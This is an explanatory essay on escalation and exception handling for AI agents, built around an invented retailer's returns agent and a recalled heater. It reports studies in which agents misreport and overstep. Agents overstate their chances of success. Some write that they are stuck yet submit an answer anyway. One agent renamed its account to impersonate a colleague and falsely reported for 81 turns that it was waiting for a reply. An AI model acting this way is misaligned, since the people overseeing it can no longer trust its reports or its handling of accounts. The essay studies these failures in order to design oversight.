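When the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had given the agent the relevant evidence. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In another 17.8% of all runs on faulty tasks, the agent took no wrong action but didn't report a problem either, so a reviewer would never have received the case. Language models generated these tasks and judged the replies, though three human annotators each rated at least 94% of a sample as well designed.

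Instructions can conflict, just as data can, and an agent may choose between them based on where they appear. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models 1,080 scenarios with incompatible instructions. The models followed the earlier instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. A retailer whose policy contradicts itself could therefore get fairly consistent answers from its agent and mistake them for a sign that the policy is clear.

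### How low a confidence is too low

Another approach is to estimate the probability that the agent's answer is right, and escalate the case if it is too low. Chow (1957) studied this choice for machines that read characters, giving separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings.

Let *c* be the cost of a review and *L* the cost of an error. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it escalates to a reviewer who is always right, the cost is *c*. Escalation is cheaper when *c* < (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

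*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a review costs the invented retailer $6 and a wrong decision on an ordinary return costs it $120. The threshold is 1 − 6/120 = 0.95, so the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 95% likely to be right. If reviewers err 2% of the time and their mistakes also cost $120, each escalation costs $6 plus an expected $2.40, and the threshold falls to 1 − 8.40/120 = 0.93.

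The technical literature usually sets the cost of an error at 1. Chow's rule, as given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), is then to reject a case if the highest probability for any answer is at or below 1 − *c*. To apply it, the retailer only needs a score that puts each case on the correct side of the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

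That score still has to be reasonably accurate near the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. The retailer could set one for refunds and another for refusals.

### Agents overestimate their chances

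When a well-calibrated agent reports 95% confidence, it is right about 95% of the time. Several experiments from 2026 found that agents fall far short of this.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues ran three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. They then asked a second agent, built on the same model, for the probability that each finished attempt was correct. The second agent could read the code but not run the tests. *Last Step Matters* (2026) collected confidence alongside each tool call in long tasks.

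| Agent and moment | Mean stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, reviewing a finished attempt | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reviewing a finished attempt | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reviewing a finished attempt | 61% | 27% |
| Long tasks in *Last Step Matters*, halfway through | 77% | 31% |
| Long tasks in *Last Step Matters*, at the end | 65% | 31% |

In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting them. All of them overestimated it, by amounts ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on the easier of two test sets to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the harder one. The models lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

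A company that escalates only the cases an agent doubts could miss many failures, because agents are overconfident about failed attempts more often than they are underconfident about successful ones. Across all the methods Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, rather than to verify the solution, cut the share of failed attempts it was confident in from 72% to 45%.

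A company can also correct the confidence scores afterwards, using past results to learn how often a stated 73% confidence proves right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this because it found self-reported confidence useful for ranking cases but not as a probability. On the GPT-5.2-Codex reviews, the corrected estimates matched the actual success rates almost exactly. But the original scores barely separated good attempts from bad ones. Given one success and one failure, the success had the higher score only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After correction, such scores would all be close to the average success rate, so the threshold would send nearly every case to a person, or almost none.

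These were hard tasks that agents mostly failed, and a returns agent that gets most cases right can't be overconfident by as much. The retailer would need to measure the gap between the agent's confidence and its accuracy on the retailer's own cases before relying on a threshold of 0.95.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides an error guarantee without relying on the model's own probabilities. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide which cases to escalate. Suppose the only possible answers are "refund" and "refuse", and the retailer has 1,000 past cases with known correct answers, called calibration cases. For a new case, the software tries each answer. It scores how strange the case would be with that answer, then calculates the share of all the cases that are at least as strange. If the share is above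 a chosen level, such as 5%, the software keeps that answer. If one answer remains, the agent uses it. The software escalates the case if both answers remain, which means the case is ambiguous, or if neither does, which means it is unlike the earlier ones.

In the long run, the answers that remain will include the correct one in 95% of cases. The agent's error rate on the cases it settles can still be higher than 5%, because when both answers remain, one of them must be correct, so all the errors fall among the other cases. Suppose both answers remain in 4,000 of 10,000 cases and exactly one remains in the other 6,000. The agent settles those 6,000, and all 500 expected errors are among them, an error rate of 8.3%.

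The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases closely enough to be exchangeable with them, meaning that every order in which the cases could have arrived is equally probable. A recall breaks this assumption because the retailer collected its calibration cases before it happened. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across all cases. If 10,000 customers wrote in and 30 of them owned the heater, the agent could wrongly refuse all 30 and raise its overall error rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

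### Repeated runs and distance from past cases

The software can also run a case several times and escalate it if the answers differ. This catches cases with borderline facts or ambiguous wording, and the model doesn't have to state its confidence. It misses any mistake that all the runs share. In the heater case, every run would probably find the same 30-day rule.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models predicted success or failure before starting each task. They agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When told to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

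A detector can instead measure how far a case lies from past ones. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where a model can't reliably pick the right answer, from novelty rejection, where a case differs too much from the training data. A separate novelty filter is easy to add in front of any model, but it doesn't learn from the model's mistakes.

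Detection also depends on what counts as distance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common detectors measure uncertainty or distance in the model's internal features, not whether an input comes from outside the training data. They found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem. At the returns desk, a request to return twelve identical lamps may look very unusual even though the policy covers it. A $340 heater returned on day 45 looks like any other late return of an expensive appliance. A detector that reads the customer's message might notice the recall if the customer mentions it, but otherwise nothing in the claim is unusual.

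### Right about the policy, wrong about the heater

Suppose the hypothetical returns agent is 97% confident that the policy excludes the heater request. The agent is right about the policy and may be perfectly calibrated. It refuses the request because its confidence is above the 95% threshold.

The retailer needed to know what to do for someone with a recalled product, but the agent answered a question about the policy that left out the recall. An agent that doesn't realize that the rules don't fit a case may be no less confident in its answer. By contrast, uncertainty within the rules, such as whether the parcel arrived 29 or 31 days earlier, would have lowered the agent's confidence, and checking the delivery record would have resolved it.

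Adjusting the threshold doesn't help, because an agent that doesn't know about the recall treats the heater like every other late return. Assume that a refusal is wrong whenever the policy doesn't fit the case. The probability that a refusal is right is then 0.97 times the probability that the policy fits, which the agent can only estimate from the average for late requests. If the policy fits 99% of them, the result is 0.960, and the agent refuses them all. If it fits 97%, the result is 0.941, and the agent escalates them all.

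The $120 has the same weakness, because it is the cost of an error on an ordinary return. If wrongly refusing a recalled heater cost the retailer $5,000 on average, the threshold would be 0.9988, and 97% would be much too low. But the software could use the $5,000 figure only if it had information about the recall.

Software engineers have a similar problem with specifications. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, from a model gap, between the world and how the system represents it. The heater case involves both gaps, since the retailer never specified what should happen after a recall and its order data don't include recalls. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that verification alone cannot close either gap, and leaves them to human approval and evidence from actual use. A second agent that checked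 the refusal against the returns policy would approve it.

Training the agent to estimate its confidence better helps only if somebody records the right outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that confidence at each step should predict whether the whole task will succeed, rather than whether the current step is correct. This target is sensible, but if the retailer's system counts every closed claim without a complaint as a success, the agent will learn to be confident about refusing claims for recalled heaters. To catch this case, the retailer needs information from outside the claim, such as a regulator's recall list or a sudden rise in returns of one product.

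### Whether agents ask for help

An agent can also flag a case itself by asking a person. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half software changes. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information the agent needed for each task. For example, one database task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those that targeted one of the gaps. The table gives the results for the database queries, where a pass means at least one success in three attempts.

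| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model passed more than 9.4% of the software tasks when it had to ask about gaps in them. The pass rates are a harsh measure, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The last two columns are more useful for designing a workflow. They show that GPT-5.3-Codex missed 86% of the gaps and that nearly two-thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions were false alarms.

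The timing of the questions matters too. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the gaps when it could read the task but not look at the database, so asking an agent at the start whether anything is unclear would miss most of them. Agents also don't always act on the problems they recognise. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to alignment, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

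Instructions to ask more often don't reliably help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only a prompt either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. Training looks more promising. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database queries also improved its questions about software.

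Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest set of measurements from real use, covering about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

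This is only modestly encouraging, because a count of the agent's stops leaves out the times it should have stopped and didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the results. Claude also classified the sessions. A programmer watching the screen can answer a question in seconds, whereas a returns agent may have to leave a customer waiting.

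### False alarms and missed exceptions

When a review costs $6 and an error costs $120, one missed error costs as much as 20 false alarms. If reviewers were always right, a detector would pay for itself if more than 5% of the cases it flagged were real errors. With reviewers who err 2% of the time, the threshold is 7%, so a detector can be worth using even when nine in ten of the cases it flags are false alarms.

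But most cases are ordinary, so even a small increase in the rate of false alarms adds many reviews. Suppose the invented agent wrongly settles 94 of the 9,400 requests it handles alone each month. A detector that catches 80% of those errors and also flags 5% of the correct decisions produces about 540 reviews. They cost $3,240 and, with perfect reviewers, prevent about $9,000 of losses. A more sensitive detector that catches 95% of the errors but flags 30% of the correct decisions produces about 2,880 reviews, on top of the 600 cases that the agent already escalates, and the reviewers may not have time for them. It catches 14 more errors and costs about $14,000 more, or $1,000 for each extra error caught. That is worth paying for claims where an error costs $5,000, but not for late returns, where an error costs $120. The retailer should set the sensitivity separately for different kinds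 of claim, as far as it can tell them apart.

False alarms are also much easier to notice than missed exceptions. Each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, while a missed exception looks like any other closed case until the customer complains or someone checks a sample. If the retailer adjusts its detectors mainly in response to reviewers' complaints, it will probably make them not sensitive enough.

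## Routing an exception to someone who can decide it

Once a detector flags a case, the workflow needs an instruction for the unfinished work and a person to receive the case. Researchers had worked out much of how to handle unfinished work before AI agents existed. Who should receive the case depends on whether the agent lacks a fact, permission or a rule.

### Workflow exception patterns

In 2006, Russell and colleagues reviewed the research literature and the workflow products then on sale, and found five types of event that software could detect and designers could write a handler for. The examples below come from the invented retailer.

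| Type of exception | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work item failure | A step cannot go any further | The refund tool crashes halfway through a payment |
| Deadline expiry | A step is not finished in time | No reviewer has answered by the end of the day |
| Resource unavailability | The step lacks data or a person | The only person who can approve large refunds is on leave |
| External trigger | Something outside the step affects it | The courier finds a parcel it had reported lost |
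| Constraint violation | A condition that must always hold is broken | The refunds on an order exceed what the customer paid |

For each type of exception, the designer makes three choices. One is what to do with the work item, which is a single step in a single case, such as paying the refund on a particular order. The software offers a work item to one or more people or programs, allocates it to one of them, and records that it has started. Russell and colleagues list 15 options, depending on how far the item has got. The software can leave the item alone, give it to someone else, restart it, or force it to end as either failed or completed. After a forced end, the steps that follow go ahead only if the item is marked as completed.

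The designer also chooses what happens to the rest of the case. It can continue, or the software can remove some or all of the remaining steps, either in this case or in every case of the same process. Finally, the designer chooses whether to roll back, compensate or do nothing to recover. With 15 options for the work item, three for the case and three for recovery, there are 135 possible patterns, although many don't suit a given type of exception.

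Suppose the returns agent refunds $80 for a toaster, but the payment provider's confirmation gets lost. The agent tries again, and the customer receives $160. This breaks the rule that refunds may not exceed the price. One suitable pattern is SFF-CWC-COM:

- SFF (force-fail a started item): the software stops the payment step and marks it as failed, so the automatic message confirming the refund does not go out.
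- CWC (continue the workflow case): the other steps go on, and the warehouse still inspects the toaster.
- COM (compensate): the software starts a task that the designers chose beforehand. It asks the provider to cancel the second payment. If the customer already has the money, a person decides whether to ask for it back.

A rollback would be worse here. It would return the retailer's records to their state before the step began, so they would show that the customer was still owed $80. The agent might then pay a third time.

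### Rollback and compensation

Rollback restores an earlier state, while compensation takes a new action to make up for an old one. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Many business actions aren't reversible in this sense. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, points out that a payment or a message often can't be literally undone because its effects lie outside the agent's control. *Exception Handling Patterns for Process Modeling* (Lerner, Christov and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of offsetting a card charge with a credit, which corrects the balance but leaves the charge on record.

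Designers can pair each action in advance with a compensating action that makes up for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed this for databases in 1987. Their "saga" breaks a long transaction into small ones, each with its own compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents. The software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally works backwards through the log to compensate for earlier calls, for example by cancelling a booked flight. The reverse order matters because later actions may depend on earlier ones.

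One of their tests asked an agent to book flights for three people. The third booking was certain to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary agent failed all three runs, even when its prompt explained how to recover, while the logging software succeeded in two of three. With GPT-5.4, all four approaches the researchers compared failed every run. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but the results give little reason to assume that a stronger model will undo its completed steps when a later one fails.

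The software also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. This is dangerous at a returns desk, where an email telling a customer that a refund is on its way has no matching "unsend" tool, yet the customer may rely on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a safer arrangement, in which the organisation sorts actions beforehand into those it can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and the agent needs explicit authorisation for the last group. Even with this arrangement, when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may disturb another's.

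### A route for everything else

Russell and colleagues let designers attach a handler to one task, a group of tasks, a process or every process in the organisation, and the most specific handler takes precedence. The retailer could write one handler for late inspections and a broader one for all other missed deadlines. But even the broadest handler responds only to the type of exception its designers expected. Russell and colleagues also assume the software recognises the type at once.

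An unanticipated case has no type, so none of the handlers applies to it. The retailer therefore needs a general route to a person for any case that no rule or handler settles. Nobody has to classify the case before using this route. It should be open to the agent, the customer and the staff, since any of them may notice the problem first.

Lerner and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for processes that try one alternative after another. If every alternative fails, the process raises a new exception that a higher level has to handle, and in an organisation the highest level has to be a person.

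Planned handlers are still worth writing. Lerner and colleagues examined a chemotherapy process model that computer scientists had built over about a year of talking to medical staff. Of its 467 steps, 207 dealt with exceptions. Across that process and one for resolving labour disputes, 76 of 78 exceptional situations fitted the patterns in their catalogue. But experts had described all 78 in advance, so the fit doesn't show whether the catalogue would cover a situation nobody had thought of.

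### SHIELDA

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the three-part handler to language-model agents. It lists 36 exception types drawn from 55 earlier studies and groups them by 12 "artifacts", the parts of an agent or its surroundings where something goes wrong. The exceptions include an ambiguous goal, poisoned memory, an unavailable tool and a conflict between two agents.

In one design, a classifier identifies the exception's type, the affected artifact, and whether it arose while the agent was planning or acting. It then looks up a handler in a registry of 48 patterns. Each pattern specifies a local action, such as retrying a call or asking the user to clarify; whether to continue, skip the step or abort; and whether to roll back, compensate or attempt no recovery. If the handler fails, an escalation controller passes the problem to a person, another agent or a backup module.

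The researchers tried the design on AutoPR, an agent that proposes changes to software on GitHub. They asked it to add a reviewer to a proposed change, using a made-up account name, and to note in a file that a review had been requested. As they had hoped, the agent planned to edit a protected file, and GitHub rejected the change. Retrying would have failed the same way. They traced the problem to the agent's plan and gave the agent a new prompt prohibiting such edits. It then completed a change that didn't include the protected file.

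This demonstration used one agent and one exception, which the researchers had engineered. They analysed the logs by hand instead of using SHIELDA's logging component, and they did not compare the result with a simpler remedy, such as showing the agent GitHub's error message. The success is also questionable. The agent wrote a file asking the made-up user for a review and recorded that it had requested one. Zhou and colleagues count this as fulfilling the user's goal, but a coworker would probably have asked who the reviewer was supposed to be.

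Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the system on new types of exception, and they leave the routing of unclassifiable ones to future work. None of their 36 exception types covers a gap in the organisation's own policy. In the heater case, the tools work and the goal is clear, so the classifier might find nothing wrong.

### What the agent is missing

A person can help only if they have what the agent lacks, so the retailer should route cases by what is missing.

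| Missing | Example | Who can supply it | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Two records disagree about whether a parcel arrived | The customer, the courier or the warehouse | A fact, to which it applies the existing rule |
| Authority | A $340 refund on day 10 | Someone with a higher limit | Approval or refusal of this refund |
| A rule | A $340 refund for a recalled heater on day 45 | Someone who may set policy on recalls | A decision on this claim and a rule for later ones |

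Routing a case by seniority alone can send it to the wrong person, which wastes time or produces a poor answer. A manager who receives a question about a missing parcel will have to call the warehouse, which the agent could have done. A reviewer with authority over refund amounts may decide the heater case as though it were an expensive late return.

When a case lacks more than one thing, it usually makes sense to establish the facts first, because they may bring the case back under an existing rule. If several rules seem to apply and staff can't tell which one does, the case should go to someone who knows the rules well, even if that person can't change them. If the agent can't tell what is missing, it should use the general route rather than pick the nearest category.

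The retailer can offer a case to a pool of reviewers or allocate it to one person. A pool copes better with illness and holidays. But reviewers who choose their own work may leave a strange case for someone else, and two reviewers may decide similar cases differently. A pool therefore suits ordinary questions of fact and authority, where a clear rule keeps the answers consistent. A case without a rule should go to a single role, with a deputy for absences. In 2006, none of the eight workflow products and languages that Russell and colleagues assessed could treat an unavailable person as an exception.

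### While the case waits

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong when an agent asks for help. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some program code. Instead, the agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the work undone and the account still renamed.

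A returns agent should be able to hand the case to a tool that selects the recipient, confirms delivery and starts a timer, rather than having to find the right person itself. In the meantime, the agent may do work that will be useful whatever the answer, such as asking for a photograph of the serial number or telling the customer when to expect a reply. It should not pay, refuse or promise anything. The agent does not need to keep running while it waits, because the software can save the case and start it again when the answer arrives.

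### When nobody answers

The retailer must decide what happens when the timer runs out. In a warehouse example from Russell and colleagues, a worker misses the deadline for picking an order. The software reassigns the job, checks whether the order can still leave within 48 hours, and credits the customer's account if it can't. The retailer could similarly offer an unanswered case to a second reviewer after four working hours and to a manager after a day. It must also choose where this chain ends and what happens by default if nobody has answered by then.

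The agent could stop, which suits an action that would be hard to reverse, such as banning a customer from making returns. But Wang and colleagues note that stopping can preserve safety while keeping the task from being completed. A customer who hears nothing about a dangerous heater has in effect been refused, without being given a reason to dispute.

Proceeding without an answer is acceptable when a rule covers the case and a mistake would cost little. If the only doubt about a $15 refund is whether the parcel arrived on day 29 or day 31, the retailer may prefer to pay if nobody responds within a day. Above the agent's authority limit, the same default would approve requests just because the queue was slow. Fraudsters could send unusual requests in the week after Christmas and wait for the deadline to pass.

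The remaining default is a safe temporary action. Lerner and colleagues call the general pattern "deferred fixing". In their example, a traveller books a flight while the website for choosing seats is down. The process records that the seats are still to be chosen, goes on to book the hotel and car, and later checks whether anyone has chosen the seats. Without the record and the check, the temporary arrangement would become permanent.

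For the heater, the agent could suspend the return deadline, send the customer the regulator's safety notice, and tell them the date by which they will get an answer. None of this commits the retailer to a refund or rules one out. Temporary actions like these are the best default for most cases without a rule, provided a person has already approved the list of them. Otherwise the agent would have to judge what is safe in a situation nobody planned for.

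### Resuming a paused case

When the agent resumes after a pause, it may also repeat what it has already done, and the facts may have changed.

Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents restored from a saved state could repeat actions they had already completed, including payments. Conventional software prevents this by attaching a key to each request, so that the payment system recognises a retry and ignores it. But a language model rewrites the request each time, and if the key depends on the wording, the retry may get a different key and go through as a second payment. The retailer's software should create the key itself, from the case number and the approved action, and check the payment record before the agent resumes.

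Restoring the agent's saved state often wouldn't correct its mistake either. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to assess 95 failed runs. The model judged that going back to the point just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. Nobody has yet checked these judgments against human ones. The runs came from question-answering and programming tests, so they aren't direct evidence about repeated payments.

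The facts behind an approval can change even if the agent does nothing wrong. Suppose a reviewer approves the $340 refund on Tuesday, the manufacturer sends the customer a new heater on Wednesday, and the agent resumes on Thursday. The approval is genuine, but the facts it relied on have changed. Each approval should therefore state the amount, the facts it relies on and an expiry date. Immediately before paying, the software should check those facts again and return the case to the reviewer if any have changed. Checking only when the agent resumes is not enough, because the facts may change between then and the payment.

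### How many cases one reviewer can take

All these routes depend on someone having time to answer. If a case takes 12 minutes on average, one reviewer with 160 hours a month can decide 800 cases. The returns agent escalates 600 a month, so the reviewer seems to have plenty of time.

But cases don't arrive at even intervals, and some take longer than others, so a queue forms even when the reviewer has spare hours. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the single-server queue, the mean time from a case's arrival to its decision is

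*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of cases the reviewer can decide in an hour and *λ* is the number that arrive. Here *μ* is 5. At 600 cases a month, *λ* is 3.75, and *W* is 1/1.25 hours, or 48 minutes.

| Cases a month | Arrivals an hour | Reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.75 | 75% | 48 minutes |
| 760 | 4.75 | 95% | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 6.25 | All of it | No stable figure: the backlog grows by 200 cases a month |

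In this model, increasing the number of cases by about a quarter, from 600 to 760 a month, makes the mean time five times as long. A four-hour timer would then run out on 37% of cases, up from fewer than 1%.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that handling times average 12 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that one reviewer takes the cases in order, that nobody withdraws a case, and that the queue has settled into its long-run pattern. All times are working hours. Real returns bunch up after holidays and recalls, and reviewers attend meetings, so actual waits would often be longer.

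Better detection gives reviewers more cases. The less sensitive of the two detectors compared earlier would add about 540 reviews a month to the existing 600, for a total of 1,140. One reviewer would fall behind by 340 cases a month. With two reviewers sharing a queue, a case would take about 24 minutes on average, including the wait, under the same assumptions. Sharing helps because neither reviewer sits idle while cases are waiting. At 1,520 cases a month, the average would be about two hours with a shared queue and four hours with separate queues of 760 cases each.

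### The heater bypasses the refund queue

The recalled heater case could easily end up in this queue, since it arrives as a request for money above the agent's limit. A conscientious reviewer might spend 12 minutes on it and approve the $340 as a goodwill gesture. A different reviewer might refuse the next owner who makes the same request.

Suppose the retailer sold 900 of these heaters. Deciding the claims one at a time would take 180 hours, more than a reviewer works in a month, and could produce inconsistent answers about a safety risk. Refunding all 900 would cost $306,000. A reviewer whose job is to approve single refunds shouldn't commit the retailer to paying or refusing that sum by deciding the first claim.

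The claim should therefore go directly to whoever has the authority to set the retailer's policy on recalls, with the product-safety staff supplying the facts. If it reaches the refund queue anyway, the reviewer needs a way to mark it "no rule" and pass it on without having to approve or refuse it first. The software can then open a single question about the recalled model and attach every claim for that model, so all the owners get the same temporary protection and wait for the same answer. The software should also search closed claims, because the agent may have refused some owners before anyone noticed the recall.

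## Naming the decision owner and settling who answers for the outcome

A claim can reach the right team without anyone there having the authority to decide it. The invented retailer has a route for cases without a rule, but it may never have told anyone that they are responsible for deciding recalls. It needs a decision owner, a named person or role that has authority over a class of decisions and must answer for them.

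Answering for a decision means explaining it to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. An agent can explain a refusal fluently, and the retailer can switch it off afterwards, but neither makes the agent accountable, because it has no pay or position to lose. If a company names the agent as the decision owner, nobody answers for the outcome.

### The case, the rule and the system

The heater claim calls for three decisions, which needn't belong to the same person.

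| What someone owns | What they may decide | The question about the heater | Owner in the invented retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | What one customer gets | Does the customer who wrote on day 45 get $340? | Senior refunds reviewer |
| The rule | What every customer in that position gets | Do all 900 buyers get a refund, whatever the date? | Head of product safety |
| The system | What the agent may do, and whether it runs | May the agent go on refusing claims for this model? | Manager of the returns workflow |

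The workflow manager should act first, because the agent could refuse another heater owner at any minute, and blocking refusals for one heater model doesn't commit the retailer to paying anyone. The head of product safety can then take a day or two to set the policy. The reviewer will still have to decide some cases after that. For example, a customer may have taken the heater to the dump after reading the safety notice and have nothing to send back.

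A new policy takes effect only once someone changes the workflow. If the head of product safety announces refunds for everyone but the workflow manager doesn't change the agent's instructions and the refund tool's limits, the agent will keep citing the 30-day rule. In a small shop, one person may hold all three kinds of ownership but still has to do all three jobs.

Rule ownership is probably the easiest to lose, because software keeps applying a rule long after the people who understood it have left. iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules* describes an example that predates AI agents. Services Australia, the government's welfare payments agency, calculates the age pension on a 40-year-old mainframe. In 2024 it told the federal auditor that it had no document listing the rules the system applies. A June 2010 update had introduced an error that remained unresolved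 for a decade and led to A$19.8 million in overpayments. The agency has agreed to write the rules down, which will help if somebody also has the authority to change them.

### Three tests of ownership

The person named as decision owner can do the job only if they have the authority to choose differently, the information to choose well, and the time and means to stop the action.

What happens when the person says no shows whether they have authority. A reviewer who can only approve the agent's proposal or send it back for rewording doesn't own the case. If the finance department can withhold the $306,000 needed to refund every heater, finance owns the rule in practice, even if the head of product safety has the title of rule owner.

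The pension staff at Services Australia lacked the information, through no fault of their own. The audit quoted by iTnews found that the agency had no process for calculating a payment independently of the system. The agency trained staff to trust the system's figures and taught them little about working out a payment by hand, so they could look at a wrong pension without knowing it was wrong. A refunds reviewer is in the same position if the screen shows the price, the date and the 30-day rule, but not the recall.

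Time and means matter most for the system owner. The invented agent settles about 313 requests a day without a person, so a manager who learns of a problem from a weekly report may be about 2,200 decisions late. The manager may also have the authority to suspend the agent but no way to do it, for instance because only the supplier can switch it off and its help desk is closed on Sundays. A retailer can check for this with a simple drill in which it asks the person on duty on a quiet evening to stop all refusals for one product, and times how long that takes.

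Someone who fails a test needs either the missing power or a different role. For example, a reviewer who cannot see recalls may still be the one who decides whether a parcel arrived.

### Responsibility charts

Many companies write ownership down in a responsibility chart, often called a RACI chart after its four roles. The responsible person does the work. The accountable person answers for it, and by convention each task has exactly one. People in the consulted role give advice before the decision, and people in the informed role hear about it afterwards. (In ordinary speech, and in most philosophy, "responsible" is closer to what the chart calls "accountable".) For the heater, a chart might look like this:

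| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide one claim | Reviewer on duty | Senior refunds reviewer | Warehouse | Customer |
| Set the policy for the recalled model | Product-safety analyst | Head of product safety | Finance, legal | All reviewers |
| Stop the agent from refusing these claims | Engineer on call | Manager of the returns workflow | Agent's supplier | Head of product safety |

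Filling in such a chart often reveals that a task has no owner, or has two. But the chart depends on three conditions that are harder to meet in agent workflows: people know the tasks in advance, each task stays inside one organisation, and the accountable person has the power the chart implies.

In a shared queue, reviewers may leave an unusual case to each other. If the chart names only the "refunds team" as accountable, it looks complete, but the case still sits in the queue. The retailer can avoid this by making the senior reviewer the owner of every case that nobody has picked up yet.

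Conflicts between departments are harder to settle. The electronics manufacturer that Strong and Miller studied had an official policy on incomplete orders, but sales and manufacturing kept disagreeing about them. A chart can give product safety and finance separate roles, but it cannot make finance pay. Someone senior to both has to settle the dispute by a date fixed in advance, or the heater owners will wait as long as the two departments argue.

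With a purchased agent, some of the people involved work for another company. The supplier may change the underlying model overnight, and the retailer's workflow manager can neither inspect the change nor discipline whoever made it. Adding the supplier's name to the chart does little unless the contract requires the supplier to announce changes and hand over records when something goes wrong. The retailer should also be able to disconnect the agent from its refund tool without anyone else's cooperation.

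When agents delegate to other agents, they create tasks that aren't on any responsibility chart. Suppose a returns agent asks a fraud-checking agent about a customer, and the fraud-checking agent asks a third agent to examine a photograph. The third agent reports that the photograph has probably been edited, the second reports this as "likely fraud", and the first refuses the refund. Each agent is owned by a different team, but nobody owns the refusal. One remedy is to attach a human owner's name and the limits of that owner's authority to the original task and pass both along with every subtask, so that no agent gains authority by being asked for help. The workflow manager would then own the refusal and have a strong reason to find out how likely it was that the photograph had been edited.

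### The responsibility gap

The chart assumes that there is always someone who can fairly answer for what the agent does. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, denied this for machines that learn. His paper *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) discussed neural networks and other learning systems long before language models, and its argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it. That requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose a different course.
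2. When a machine changes its behaviour through learning, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do or fully control it.
3. So when such a machine does harm through something it has learned, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society had to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

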